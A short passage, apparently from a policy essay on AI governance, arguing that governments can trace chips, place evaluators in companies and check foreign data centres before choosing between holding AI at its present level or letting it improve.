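Governments don't have to choose between these plans before acting. They could trace chips, place evaluators in companies and develop ways to check foreign data centres. These steps would help with every plan on the list except pure resilience, which would still gain from better information. The choice becomes harder to postpone when the first verified limits are ready, because governments would then have to decide whether to hold AI at its present level or let it improve.
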